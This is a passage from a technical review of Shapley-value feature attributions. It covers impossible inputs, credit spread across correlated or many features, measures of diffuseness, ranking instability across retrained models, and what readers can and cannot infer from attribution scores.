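Marginal values don't have that problem, but they require running the model on inputs that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an engineered feature, x₃ = x₁ · x₂. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then x₃ must be 6. But when x₁ and x₂ are known and x₃ is not, the marginal value function takes x₃ from other rows of the data, so it may run the model on 2, 3 and −1. No such case appears in the training data, so the model's output there can be almost anything.

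The effect on the scores can be large. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with an average of zero. The three models below give the same output for every real input, because x₃ always equals x₁ · x₂:

| Model | Marginal scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Conditional scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0, 0, 6 | 1, 1, 4 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 2x₃ − x₁ · x₂ | −3, −3, 12 | 1, 1, 4 |

Marginal scores are informative about how the formula is written, but they will puzzle someone who wants to know why this input got a 6, because x₁ can count for the 6, against it or not at all, depending on a difference in the formula that never affects a real prediction. A developer can also use this to hide a model's behaviour, by making the model act differently on impossible inputs than on real ones.

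Frye and colleagues show that marginal scores can go wrong without any such intent. They generated data in which 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden switch, so the readings are normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, the first five readings disagree with the other fifteen. They trained a detector that found every outlier and counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five largest scores. The marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal method combined readings from different data points, which created new outliers, and its scores partly reflected the detector's response to those.

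Real data can be just as tightly constrained. Mohseni and colleagues studied malware detectors, whose features include a file's byte frequencies, text strings and headers. Filling in some of these features from another file gives a combination that no working program would have. One variant of marginal values draws every unknown feature independently, which makes impossible inputs even more common. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts nevertheless rated this variant highest for clarity, although that rating concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

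### Credit that training has already spread

Marginal scores can also be small when features repeat each other, because training may have spread the weight across them. Ridge regression, for example, fits a linear model with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten identical columns carry a signal that needs a total weight of 10. Putting it all on one column gives a penalty of 10² = 100, while putting a weight of 1 on each column gives the same predictions with a penalty of only 10 × 1² = 10. Ridge regression therefore spreads the weight evenly, and each column gets a tenth of the marginal score that one column would get if it carried all the weight.

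This looks like dilution under a conditional value function, but here the scores describe the model accurately. The model does use all ten columns, and changing one of them has a tenth of the effect. The reader can still wrongly conclude that the signal hardly matters. The lasso penalises the absolute weights instead, which add up to 10 either way, so its penalty doesn't favour spreading them.

In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an Elastic Net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The marginal scores then recovered more of the 40 genes, doing about as well as conditional scores had for the lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores had taken six hours, so it may be easier to spread the credit in training than in the explanation.

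Tree models are less predictable. Mohseni and colleagues gave each of 20 features an exact copy and tested two programs that build tree models. With LightGBM, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit. With XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80% and others briefly gained. Mohseni and colleagues explain the uneven results by how each program chooses between identical columns as it builds its trees. This suggests that much of the shift came from training, although they present the results as confirmation that conditional values dilute credit.

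### From the model to the world

Chen and colleagues knew which genes mattered because they had simulated the drug response. Scientists who use attributions to study a disease don't know this in advance, and attributions that are "true to the data" may still misrepresent the disease.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with patients who eat breakfast before a blood-sugar test. Blood sugar depends on diabetes, on the carbohydrates in the breakfast and on random noise:

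blood sugar = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. Yet a large breakfast has a negative Shapley value, meaning that it lowers the model's predicted chance of diabetes. A patient with a blood sugar of 135 who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates has about a 66% chance of having diabetes. If the patient ate 110 grams, the chance is below 0.1%, because the breakfast accounts for nearly all of the excess sugar. A good model should use breakfast this way, and the negative value describes that use correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as medical advice.

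*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the general argument that a faithful explanation of a reliable model need not reveal how the phenomenon works, though scientists often assume it does. Reliability means only that the predictions match the outcomes, and faithfulness concerns only the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its answers in the way the phenomenon produces the outcomes, so even perfecting either one leaves that question open.

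In the first of three cases, from DeGrave and colleagues, networks detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays partly from the markers that show left and right. The infected and healthy images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The explanations showed this reliance faithfully, but nothing in them distinguished a marker from a diseased lung. The networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

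The second case is harder to catch. Suppose sick patients are positioned differently for the X-ray in every hospital where anyone can test the model. A model that relies on the positioning and a model that relies on signs of the disease would make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind would never tell them apart. Researchers would have to find or create an exception, such as a ward that positions all patients alike, and they would need to know something about the disease or the hospitals to think of one.

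In the third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input but has a different internal structure. This seems more damaging to explanations of a network's internal workings than to Shapley values, which depend only on the function and the data, not on how the model computes its outputs. In the breakfast example, high blood sugar predicts diabetes, but diabetes causes the high blood sugar. This example is a better warning for users of feature attributions, because the model can be as accurate as the data allows and the scores can be correct without showing the direction of cause and effect.

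According to Oh and Jin, an attribution can still suggest how a phenomenon might work if there is independent theory or evidence to compare it with, but it can't establish on its own how the phenomenon does work. They accept that researchers could make a faithful explanation describe the world by building causal knowledge into the model, but that knowledge then comes from the researchers and not from the explanation. The same is true of Martin and Haufe's remedy, a modified version of Shapley values that gives breakfast no importance for diabetes. To calculate these values, Martin and Haufe had to supply a diagram of what causes what.

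## Can credit be spread thin when no feature is redundant?

Credit can be spread thin even when all features are independent and none is redundant. The model may add up many small effects, or its output may depend on a combination of features that have no effect individually. In both cases, marginal and conditional values agree because the features are independent.

### Many small effects

Suppose a lender's model adds up the contributions of 81 independent features of an applicant. For one applicant, income raises the output by 0.20 and each of the other 80 features raises it by 0.01, which puts the output 1.00 above the baseline. The model has no joint effects, so each feature contributes the same amount whatever order the features are added in, and its Shapley value is exactly that amount.

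A chart of the scores can still mislead. The ten largest add up to 0.20 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.29, or 29% of the total. With an average income, the same applicant would still be 0.80 above the baseline, but income's bar is twenty times as long as the next one, so a reader could easily take income for the main cause.

The default charts show only a few features by name. SHAP's bar plot has at most ten bars unless the user raises the limit. Its waterfall plot, which shows each score as a step from the baseline to the output, has ten rows, and the last row combines all the features that don't fit. The shapiq library, which adapted its plotting code from SHAP's, would label that row "72 other features" for this applicant. The nine named features would account for 0.28 and the last row for 0.72.

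So the waterfall plot does include the missing credit, in a last row that would be 3.6 times as long as income's. But that row doesn't identify individual features, and anyone who copies the top few features into a report will probably leave it out.

Ordinary training can produce models like this one. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that it can leave significant weight on many weak features. In the simple networks they analyse, a weight that starts at zero tends to grow in whichever direction improves the prediction, even if the feature helps only a little.

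### Effects that need every feature

Multiplication spreads credit for a different reason. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The value of a set S of known features is

v(S) = (product of the known values) × (product of the unknown features' averages)

This is zero whenever any feature is unknown. A feature therefore adds the whole output, f(x), if it comes last and nothing otherwise. Each feature comes last in 1/d of the orders, so every feature gets f(x)/d whatever its value, as Kumar and colleagues show.

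For example, if four features have the values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 2.5. If the first value were 1,000, each feature would get 250.

Equal scores make some sense here, since replacing any of the four values with its average would make the output zero. But they are a poor guide to the effect of smaller changes. Adding 1 to the first value raises the output from 10 to 11, while adding 1 to any of the others doubles it to 20. Kumar and colleagues compare the Shapley value with a cruder rule that gives every feature the same score unless it is a dummy. That rule would be useless for a linear model, and they argue that Shapley values for non-additive models are just as uninformative to someone who wants to know which change would move the prediction most.

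This seems right for the product above but too strong for non-additive models in general, because the equal split depends on the averages being zero. Suppose the lender used the same model on a population where each feature averages 1. The baseline would then be 1, the first feature would get all 9 points above it, and the other three would get nothing. With averages of zero, every set that lacks a feature is worth zero, so Shapley's formula, which uses only the values of the sets, can't distinguish the feature with a value of 10 from those with a value of 1.

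Processing the same values differently can't either. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) argues that Shapley values presuppose that a set is worth the sum of its members' scores, which is often false. The formula doesn't need this assumption, but readers make it when they add up scores. The paper's method looks for an increasing transformation of the sets' values that makes them as additive as possible, and limits how many features can have a non-zero score. This could help where, say, a set is worth only as much as its best member. But in the product with zero averages, every incomplete set has the same value, so no transformation can tell the four features apart.

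### Separating joint effects from the rest

Most models fall somewhere between a sum and a product. The Shapley value splits joint effects evenly, so a feature's score depends on the values of other features as well as its own, as Bordt and von Luxburg note in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). A score of 0.01 could be a small effect of one feature or a small share of a large joint effect of many features.

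*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced SHAP interaction values. These divide each feature's score into a main effect, which belongs to the feature alone, and a joint effect with each other feature. With only two features, this is the same division that split income's 13 points into 10 and 3.

Interaction values are less helpful when an effect needs more than two features. For the product of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives each of the six pairs a joint effect of 3.33 and each feature a main effect of −2.5. These add up to the output of 10, but they describe the model badly because no feature or pair has any effect without the other features.

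*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) calculates a separate effect for every combination of features. For this product, its method would give only a four-way effect of 10. With many features, the exact calculation is practical only for models that add up small pieces, such as trees that each use a few features.

### Measuring how thinly credit is spread

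Most measures of diffuseness start by turning the scores into shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|)

The simplest measure is the share of credit that goes to the k highest-scoring features. For the lender, the top ten get 29%, and it takes 31 features to reach half and 71 to reach 90%.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define an explanation's complexity as the entropy of its shares:

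entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −0.20 ln 0.20 − 80 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 4.01

Entropy is zero when one feature has all the credit. It reaches its maximum, ln 81 ≈ 4.39, when all 81 features have equal shares, so the entropy of the lender's explanation is close to the maximum.

Chalasani and colleagues use the Gini index, which many people know as a measure of income inequality. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

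Gini = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (d − k + 0.5)/d ≈ 0.19

A high Gini index means the credit is concentrated. The index is zero when all features have equal shares and 1 − 1/d, or about 0.99 here, when a single feature has all the credit.

The effective number of features is the number of equal shares that would have the same sum of squares:

effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ² = 1 / (0.20² + 80 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.048 ≈ 21

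| Measure | One feature has all the credit | The lender's model | All 81 shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten | 100% | 29% | 12% |
| Entropy | 0 | 4.01 | 4.39 |
| Gini index | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Effective number | 1 | 21 | 81 |

The effective number is perhaps the easiest to explain, but it weights large shares heavily. Income contributes 0.04 of the 0.048 in the denominator, so the effective number is 21 even though 21 features cover only 40% of the credit. Entropy gives small shares more weight. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equal features, which is 55 here.

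A less obvious problem with the Gini index is that it rises with the number of features the model ignores. If the dataset had 919 more such features, the index would jump from 0.19 to 0.93, although the explanation would be no more concentrated. The other three measures would stay the same. Chalasani and colleagues run into a version of this problem with mostly black images, where even an ordinary model gets a high Gini index. They therefore report how much the index changes when they train the model differently.

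Their alternative is adversarial training, which slightly alters each training example in whatever way most hurts the model's predictions. A small alteration can wipe out the signal from a weak feature, so training tends to shrink that feature's weight towards zero. On Spambase, a spam-detection dataset with 57 features, this raised the average Gini index by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%. A lasso-style penalty raised the index almost as much, by 0.15, and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Adversarial training did better on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, where it raised the index by 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the penalty, and lowered accuracy less. In both cases, the explanations became more concentrated because the model itself had changed, so the diffuse explanations of the original models weren't necessarily wrong.

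That makes low complexity a risky target. Bhatt and colleagues list it as a desirable property alongside faithfulness, and they combine several explanations of the same output into one with lower entropy. But they acknowledge that an explanation with equal scores can be both faithful and complex. For the lender's model, any explanation with much lower entropy would be false.

It is also unclear how well these measures predict what people find difficult. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes them as based on the premise that sparser explanations take less mental effort to read, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy may not match how people think of complexity.

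*What Makes a Good Explanation?* also describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez that depends on the model's behaviour as well as the scores. Their effective complexity is the smallest number of important features that keeps the model's expected loss within a chosen tolerance. Ten identical columns with equal scores have an effective number of 10, as does a product of ten features that each average zero, but keeping one of the columns is enough, while dropping any feature from the product loses the whole effect.

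### Scores that cancel

All the share-based measures discard signs, which can matter a great deal. Suppose income still scores 0.20, but forty of the other features score 0.05 and forty score −0.05. The output is now only 0.20 above the baseline, so income's score equals the entire net change. Yet income has less than 5% of the total absolute credit of 4.20, and the effective number of features is 73.5.

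Both descriptions are correct, but it would be a mistake to call income the reason. Setting the applicant's income to the average would return the output to the baseline, and so would setting any four of the features that score 0.05 to their averages.

A waterfall plot can make this hard to see because its last row shows the net sum of the remaining scores. If the plot named income, four features with small positive scores and four with small negative scores, the scores of the other 72 would cancel and the last row would show zero, although those features had a total absolute credit of 3.60. Separate rows for the positive and negative remainders would avoid this.

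The bar plot in shapiq can also hide the most strongly negative feature when it shows a single prediction. It sorts the scores from most positive to most negative, so if there are more than ten features, the last one goes into the "other features" bar. SHAP sorts by absolute value by default, which keeps a strongly negative feature near the top.

Effects can also cancel inside a single score, and neither the chart nor the measures can show this. Hiabu and colleagues consider the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the marginal score of x₁ is zero because x₁ adds 0.4 when it comes first and subtracts 0.4 when it comes second. The feature therefore looks unused by the model. Without the correlation, the score is also zero at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

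Averaging absolute scores over a dataset doesn't fully solve this, because the effects have already cancelled within each score. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each main and joint effect before adding them up.

### Three causes behind the same scores

A measure that uses only the scores cannot show why they are small. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021) also uses SHAP interaction values and compares features across many predictions. For each pair of features, it divides one feature's importance into three percentages. The part that varies with the pair's interaction values is synergy. Of what remains, the part that varies with the other feature's contributions is redundancy, and the rest is independence.

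They tested this on an artificial model with five features. Two identical columns came out as fully redundant with each other, and two features that the model simply added came out as fully independent of everything else. The fifth feature, which the model multiplied by the identical columns, had 100% synergy with each of them. These results are correct, but real features are rarely so neatly separated.

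Removing features is a more direct check. Three models could each give ten features a score of 0.10, for a total of 1.00. In the first, the features are copies of one fact. In the second, the model adds ten independent effects. In the third, the output rises only when all ten features are known. All three models would have the same scores, the same charts and the same values on all four measures of diffuseness.

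Here, removing a feature means treating it as unknown under a conditional value function, so any remaining copy still supplies the information. If a tester instead filled in removed columns without regard to their copies, a model that used all ten copies equally would lose 0.10 for each column removed and look like the second model.

| Cause of the small scores | Fall in output when one feature is removed | When five are removed | When all ten are removed | Rise when only one feature is known |
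|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: ten copies of one fact | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real dispersion: ten small independent effects | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Joint effect: all ten features needed together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

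## Does the ranking of features survive retraining the model?

All the scores so far describe a single trained model. Retraining on the same data can produce a model that predicts just as well but relies on different features, so its ranking of features may also differ.

Suppose the lender again has two income columns, one from tax returns and one from payslips, that almost always agree. One applicant is above average on both and has little debt. Three linear models could each put this applicant 16 points above the baseline and give nearly identical scores to everyone else, yet have these marginal scores:

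| Model | Tax-return income | Payslip income | Debt | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | Tax-return income |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | Payslip income |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | Debt |

The many models that fit the same data about equally well are called the Rashomon set. Each row of the table correctly describes its own model, but it would be a mistake to read any one row as a fact about lending.

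Conditional values would mostly avoid this disagreement. If the two income columns agreed exactly and debt was independent of them, each income column would have a conditional score of 5 and debt a score of 6 in all three models. The ranking would be stable, but debt would always come first because income's credit would be split between two columns.

Chance often decides which of these models you get. Many training programs make random choices, such as which rows each tree sees, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. (XGBoost produces the same model for every seed if the user turns off all random sampling, but new data can still change the ranking.)

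Gradient boosting may also affect the ranking of features, because it builds trees in sequence and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that whichever correlated feature the first tree uses keeps an advantage in later trees. They simulated a group of five equally useful features. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of the group's credit grew. When they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees, that share stayed flat.

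Their explanation is less convincing than their result. When a tree uses one column, it removes more of that column's signal than of its near copy's, so the next tree should be more likely to use the copy. Their largest model, with about 15,000 trees, also predicted worse than an ordinary tuned model, so overfitting may explain part of its unstable ranking.

### Why one ranking cannot fit every model

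A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) concerns three properties people might want from a ranking. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training could produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to efficiency. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning than usual because the ranking only has to match the model's scores, whether or not those scores describe the model well.

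The theorem's one premise is that for two correlated features, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Model A scores tax returns above payslips, and model B does the reverse.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them on top. Suppose it is tax returns.
3. A stable ranking must keep that order for model B.
4. A faithful ranking must put payslips on top for model B, which contradicts step 3.

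If the ranking puts payslips on top instead, model A produces the same contradiction. So no ranking can have all three properties.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that models can disagree. One fixed list can't match two models that rank the features differently. Caraker and colleagues support the premise with a symmetry argument. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in a good model gives an equally good model with the opposite ranking. A training program with no built-in bias toward either feature should produce each order half the time, so any fixed order will be wrong for half of the models. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues are different, since they concern what can be inferred from scores about a single model.

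The theorem treats a swap between scores of 5.01 and 4.99, which hardly matters to a reader, the same as a swap between 10 and 0, which matters a great deal. The size of the reversal is important for conditional values. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to these values when two features have equal effects and equivalent causal positions, but near copies would then have nearly equal scores anyway. Their experiment on this point doesn't settle much, because it used the SHAP software's marginal setting, and they acknowledge that it is not a definitive test.

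### How often do rankings flip?

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast-cancer dataset whose 30 features describe cell nuclei. Two measures of nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 and close average scores (0.940 and 0.901) swapped ranks 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time. In data from LendingClub, no correlated pair was unstable.

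A simple formula describes the pattern when the scores vary roughly normally from model to model:

flip rate ≈ Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores, σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average gap is zero, either order is equally likely. About 16% of models reverse the order when the average gap is one standard deviation, and about 2% do when it is two.

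The 50 breast-cancer models were also trained and tested on different data, which adds to the instability. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 had a flip rate above 10%. When Caraker and colleagues held the data fixed and changed only the seed, that number fell to 102.

They then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about the order. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

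The paper's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure changes in the top feature. A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking, and larger datasets have more pairs that could qualify.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of meeting the criterion, and a pair at 15% has about a 60% chance. (They also give 60% as the power at 10% in places, but 32% is the correct figure.)

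A small sample also produces false alarms. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of meeting the criterion. A dataset with thirty such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. The 68% figure could therefore be too high as well as too low.

### How uneven is the split?

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much more credit a boosted model gives to the correlated feature it uses first:

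score of the first feature / score of the other = 1/(1 − ρ²)

Once the model has used one of two features with correlation ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is new information. If the trees split on the two features in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ², and scores are proportional to the number of splits, then the first feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the second's. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

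Their own simulations show much smaller ratios. At a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature had between 1.3 and 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on the depth of the trees. For trees with a single split, replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² in the formula gives a ratio of 1.9, close to the measured 2.0. For trees three levels deep, the ratio stayed near 1.3 even as the correlation changed, so the formula predicts their ratio poorly.

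For the lasso, the ratio is infinite if the lasso always drops all but one of a correlated group. It often does this with near copies, but it can keep both features when each adds something of its own. For random forests, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because the trees don't depend on one another and their arbitrary choices average out.

They didn't test either result directly, but the first-mover paper offers some support for the one on forests. It measures stability by the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found a stability of 0.92 for random forests and 0.38 for a tuned boosted model.

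Many of the theoretical results have proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The impossibility theorem assumes only that two models rank the features in opposite orders. The ratio for boosting requires nine added axioms, including the ones about how trees split, and the convergence of the averaging method below requires sixteen. The proofs show only that the conclusions follow from the axioms, and the measured split counts suggest that real trees often don't satisfy them.

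### Averaging over many models

DASH, the remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, gives up completeness. The simplest version averages the SHAP scores from about 25 models trained with different seeds. The fuller version also varies the training settings, discards models that predict poorly and favours models that use different features.

On the breast-cancer data, averaging over seeds alone raised stability from 0.38 to 0.86, and the fuller version raised it to 0.93. The gain was much smaller on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, where either version raised stability from 0.958 to about 0.977. Those features came in groups of clearly different importance, so even a single model's ranking was mostly right.

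Averaging can't settle the order of two interchangeable features, since either average may come out slightly higher. The user has to decide when to call a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest comparing the average gap with its uncertainty:

Z = |average gap| / (σ/√M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, they report a tie. For the two measures of nucleus size, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so 25 models give a Z of roughly 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. That is a tie, but it only means that 25 models couldn't separate the features.

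Without the tie, the ranking of this pair still flipped 29.8% of the time when they averaged 25 models. They report no flips with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they probably had just one such average and nothing to compare it with. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

Averaging can also mislead anyone who reads only the top of the list. Suppose models A and B each give 10 points to a different income column. Their average gives 5 points to each column, so debt, with 6, moves to the top. The ranking is now stable because income's credit is split between the two columns. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total for a group of correlated features, which here would show income's full 10 points.

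Even after averaging over seeds, the ranking still depends on the data. In an experiment that varied both the seed and the data, differences between training runs accounted for 41% of the variation in a single model's scores, and differences between datasets accounted for 38%. With DASH, training runs accounted for 16% of the remaining variation and datasets for 74%.

DASH's averaged scores don't describe the deployed model, which DASH leaves unchanged. SHAP scores are additive, so averaging the signed scores of several models gives the scores of a combined model that averages their predictions, provided the baseline data are the same. A lender would have a faithful explanation if it deployed that combined model instead.

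This also narrows a disagreement with Paillard and colleagues, who recommend explaining one large ensemble instead of averaging explanations. Caraker and colleagues object that a single boosted model with 2,000 trees was no more stable than an ordinary one. This is a good reason not to explain one long sequence of trees, but it doesn't apply to an ensemble of separately trained models, because explaining that ensemble is equivalent to averaging the models' signed scores.

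### When the model stays the same

Rankings can change even if nobody retrains the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "explanation multiplicity" for the different explanations that one method can give for the same case when rerun. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks. In one set of runs, they changed the training seed and kept the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept the trained model and changed the seed that selects 100 background rows, which supply values for the unknown features. They did five runs in each set and compared every pair of runs for each case.

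Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets (392 and 988 cases). The reverse was true on the two large ones (about 45,000 cases each). This makes sense, because a model trained on more data changes less when retrained, while 100 background rows remain a small sample.

Even the top-ranked feature can change. On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit-scoring dataset, two explanations of the same neural network's prediction had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. On the two small datasets, this happened in 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. A standard measure of the numerical distance between explanations showed almost no instability in any of these cases. Small errors can reorder features with similar scores, so diffuse attributions are especially vulnerable.

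One borrower in the German Credit dataset is an extreme case of unstable rankings. The model predicted a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk, yet no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The borrower's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. For the median borrower, by contrast, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

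Two kinds of sampling can cause such changes. SHAP samples the background rows and, when there are many features, it also samples which sets of features to evaluate. Hwang and colleagues caution that their design doesn't fully separate the two, but some of their results help:

- Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and the runs had a large enough budget to cover all 1,024 sets, so the background rows are the likely cause there. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100 reduced changes in the top three from 49% of comparisons to 19%.
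- German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 sets, of which the runs covered at most 1,024. Even with all the training data as background, the top three still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for neural networks. This points to the sampling of sets.

Runs can also be made to agree without becoming more accurate. Summarising the background data by cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the resulting top three features differed from the top three with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background data was a random choice of rows.

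If the intended background is the full training data, differences between reruns of the explanation method are estimation errors, which more computation can reduce. Differences after retraining may not be errors, since each explanation can be correct for its own model.

### Which model should the explanation describe?

A rejected applicant can reasonably object to an averaged explanation, because only one model made the decision. A ranking can be both faithful to that model's scores and complete. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and note that a fixed pipeline with a fixed seed gives the same ranking every time. Their theorem concerns the range of models that training could produce. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend single-model scores with a warning about instability.

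The objection seems right for anyone asking about a single decision. If the lender uses model A, payslip income does not affect its decisions, so an average that gives payslip income 5 points would mislead the applicant.

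## What may a reader conclude from an attribution?

Suppose a rejected applicant has exact scores for the model that made the decision. The applicant still can't be sure that changing a feature with a high score would change the output, that a positive score means more of the feature is better, or that a score of zero means the feature has no effect.

A model with one feature is enough to show this. Kumar and colleagues give the example

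f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Suppose x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then (x − 1)² averages 2, so the average output is 0. When a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the output minus the average output, so here the Shapley value always equals the output.

| x | Output | Score | Effect of raising x by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0 | 0 | +0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | +0.09 |
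| 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.11 |
| 2.41 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

At x = 1 the score is +2, the highest this model can give, but any change to x lowers the output. The inputs 0.5 and 1.5 have the same score, yet raising x slightly increases the output at 0.5 and decreases it at 1.5. The score is zero at −0.41 and 2.41, where the output changes faster than in the other rows.

These scores are all correct. A score of +2 means that the output is 2 points above the model's average over the whole population. But the applicant wants to know what would happen to someone almost exactly like her, and a comparison with that average gives her little information about this.

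### Why scores don't reveal local behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They treat the reader as someone testing one hypothesis against another, for example that the output rises with income near this applicant against that it falls. The reader sees only the scores and chooses between the hypotheses by some rule, which may involve chance.

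Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader switches to the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A reader who ignores the scores and switches with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores can do better:

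specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem applies to any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values break linearity when features are correlated, because they give credit to features that the model ignores, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. But they are no safer, because conditional and marginal values are identical in a one-feature model like the one above.

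The theorem also requires some variety in the data and the models. The baseline data must include at least one training example whose value for the feature lies outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any model in it, another behaves the same way near the applicant but differently further away. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition.

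The proof changes the model far from the applicant until the scores come out as desired. Suppose the training data contains incomes of 20, 50 and 80 thousand dollars in equal numbers, and the applicant earns 50. Here are three models that use only income:

| Model | Output at 20 | At 45 | At 50 | At 55 | At 80 | Income's score at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 50 | 30 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 10 |
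| Falling near 50 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 30 | 10 |
| Flat near 50 | 45 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 10 |

All three models have an average output of 50 over the training data and an output of 60 for this applicant, so income scores 10 each time. An extra thousand dollars raises her output by a point under the first model, lowers it by a point under the second and doesn't change it under the third. Because income's score is the same in all three, no rule can distinguish the models from that score alone. The score can also change while the effect of an extra thousand stays the same. If the first model's output at 80 were 90 instead of 60, income's score would fall to zero, but an extra thousand would still raise her output by a point.

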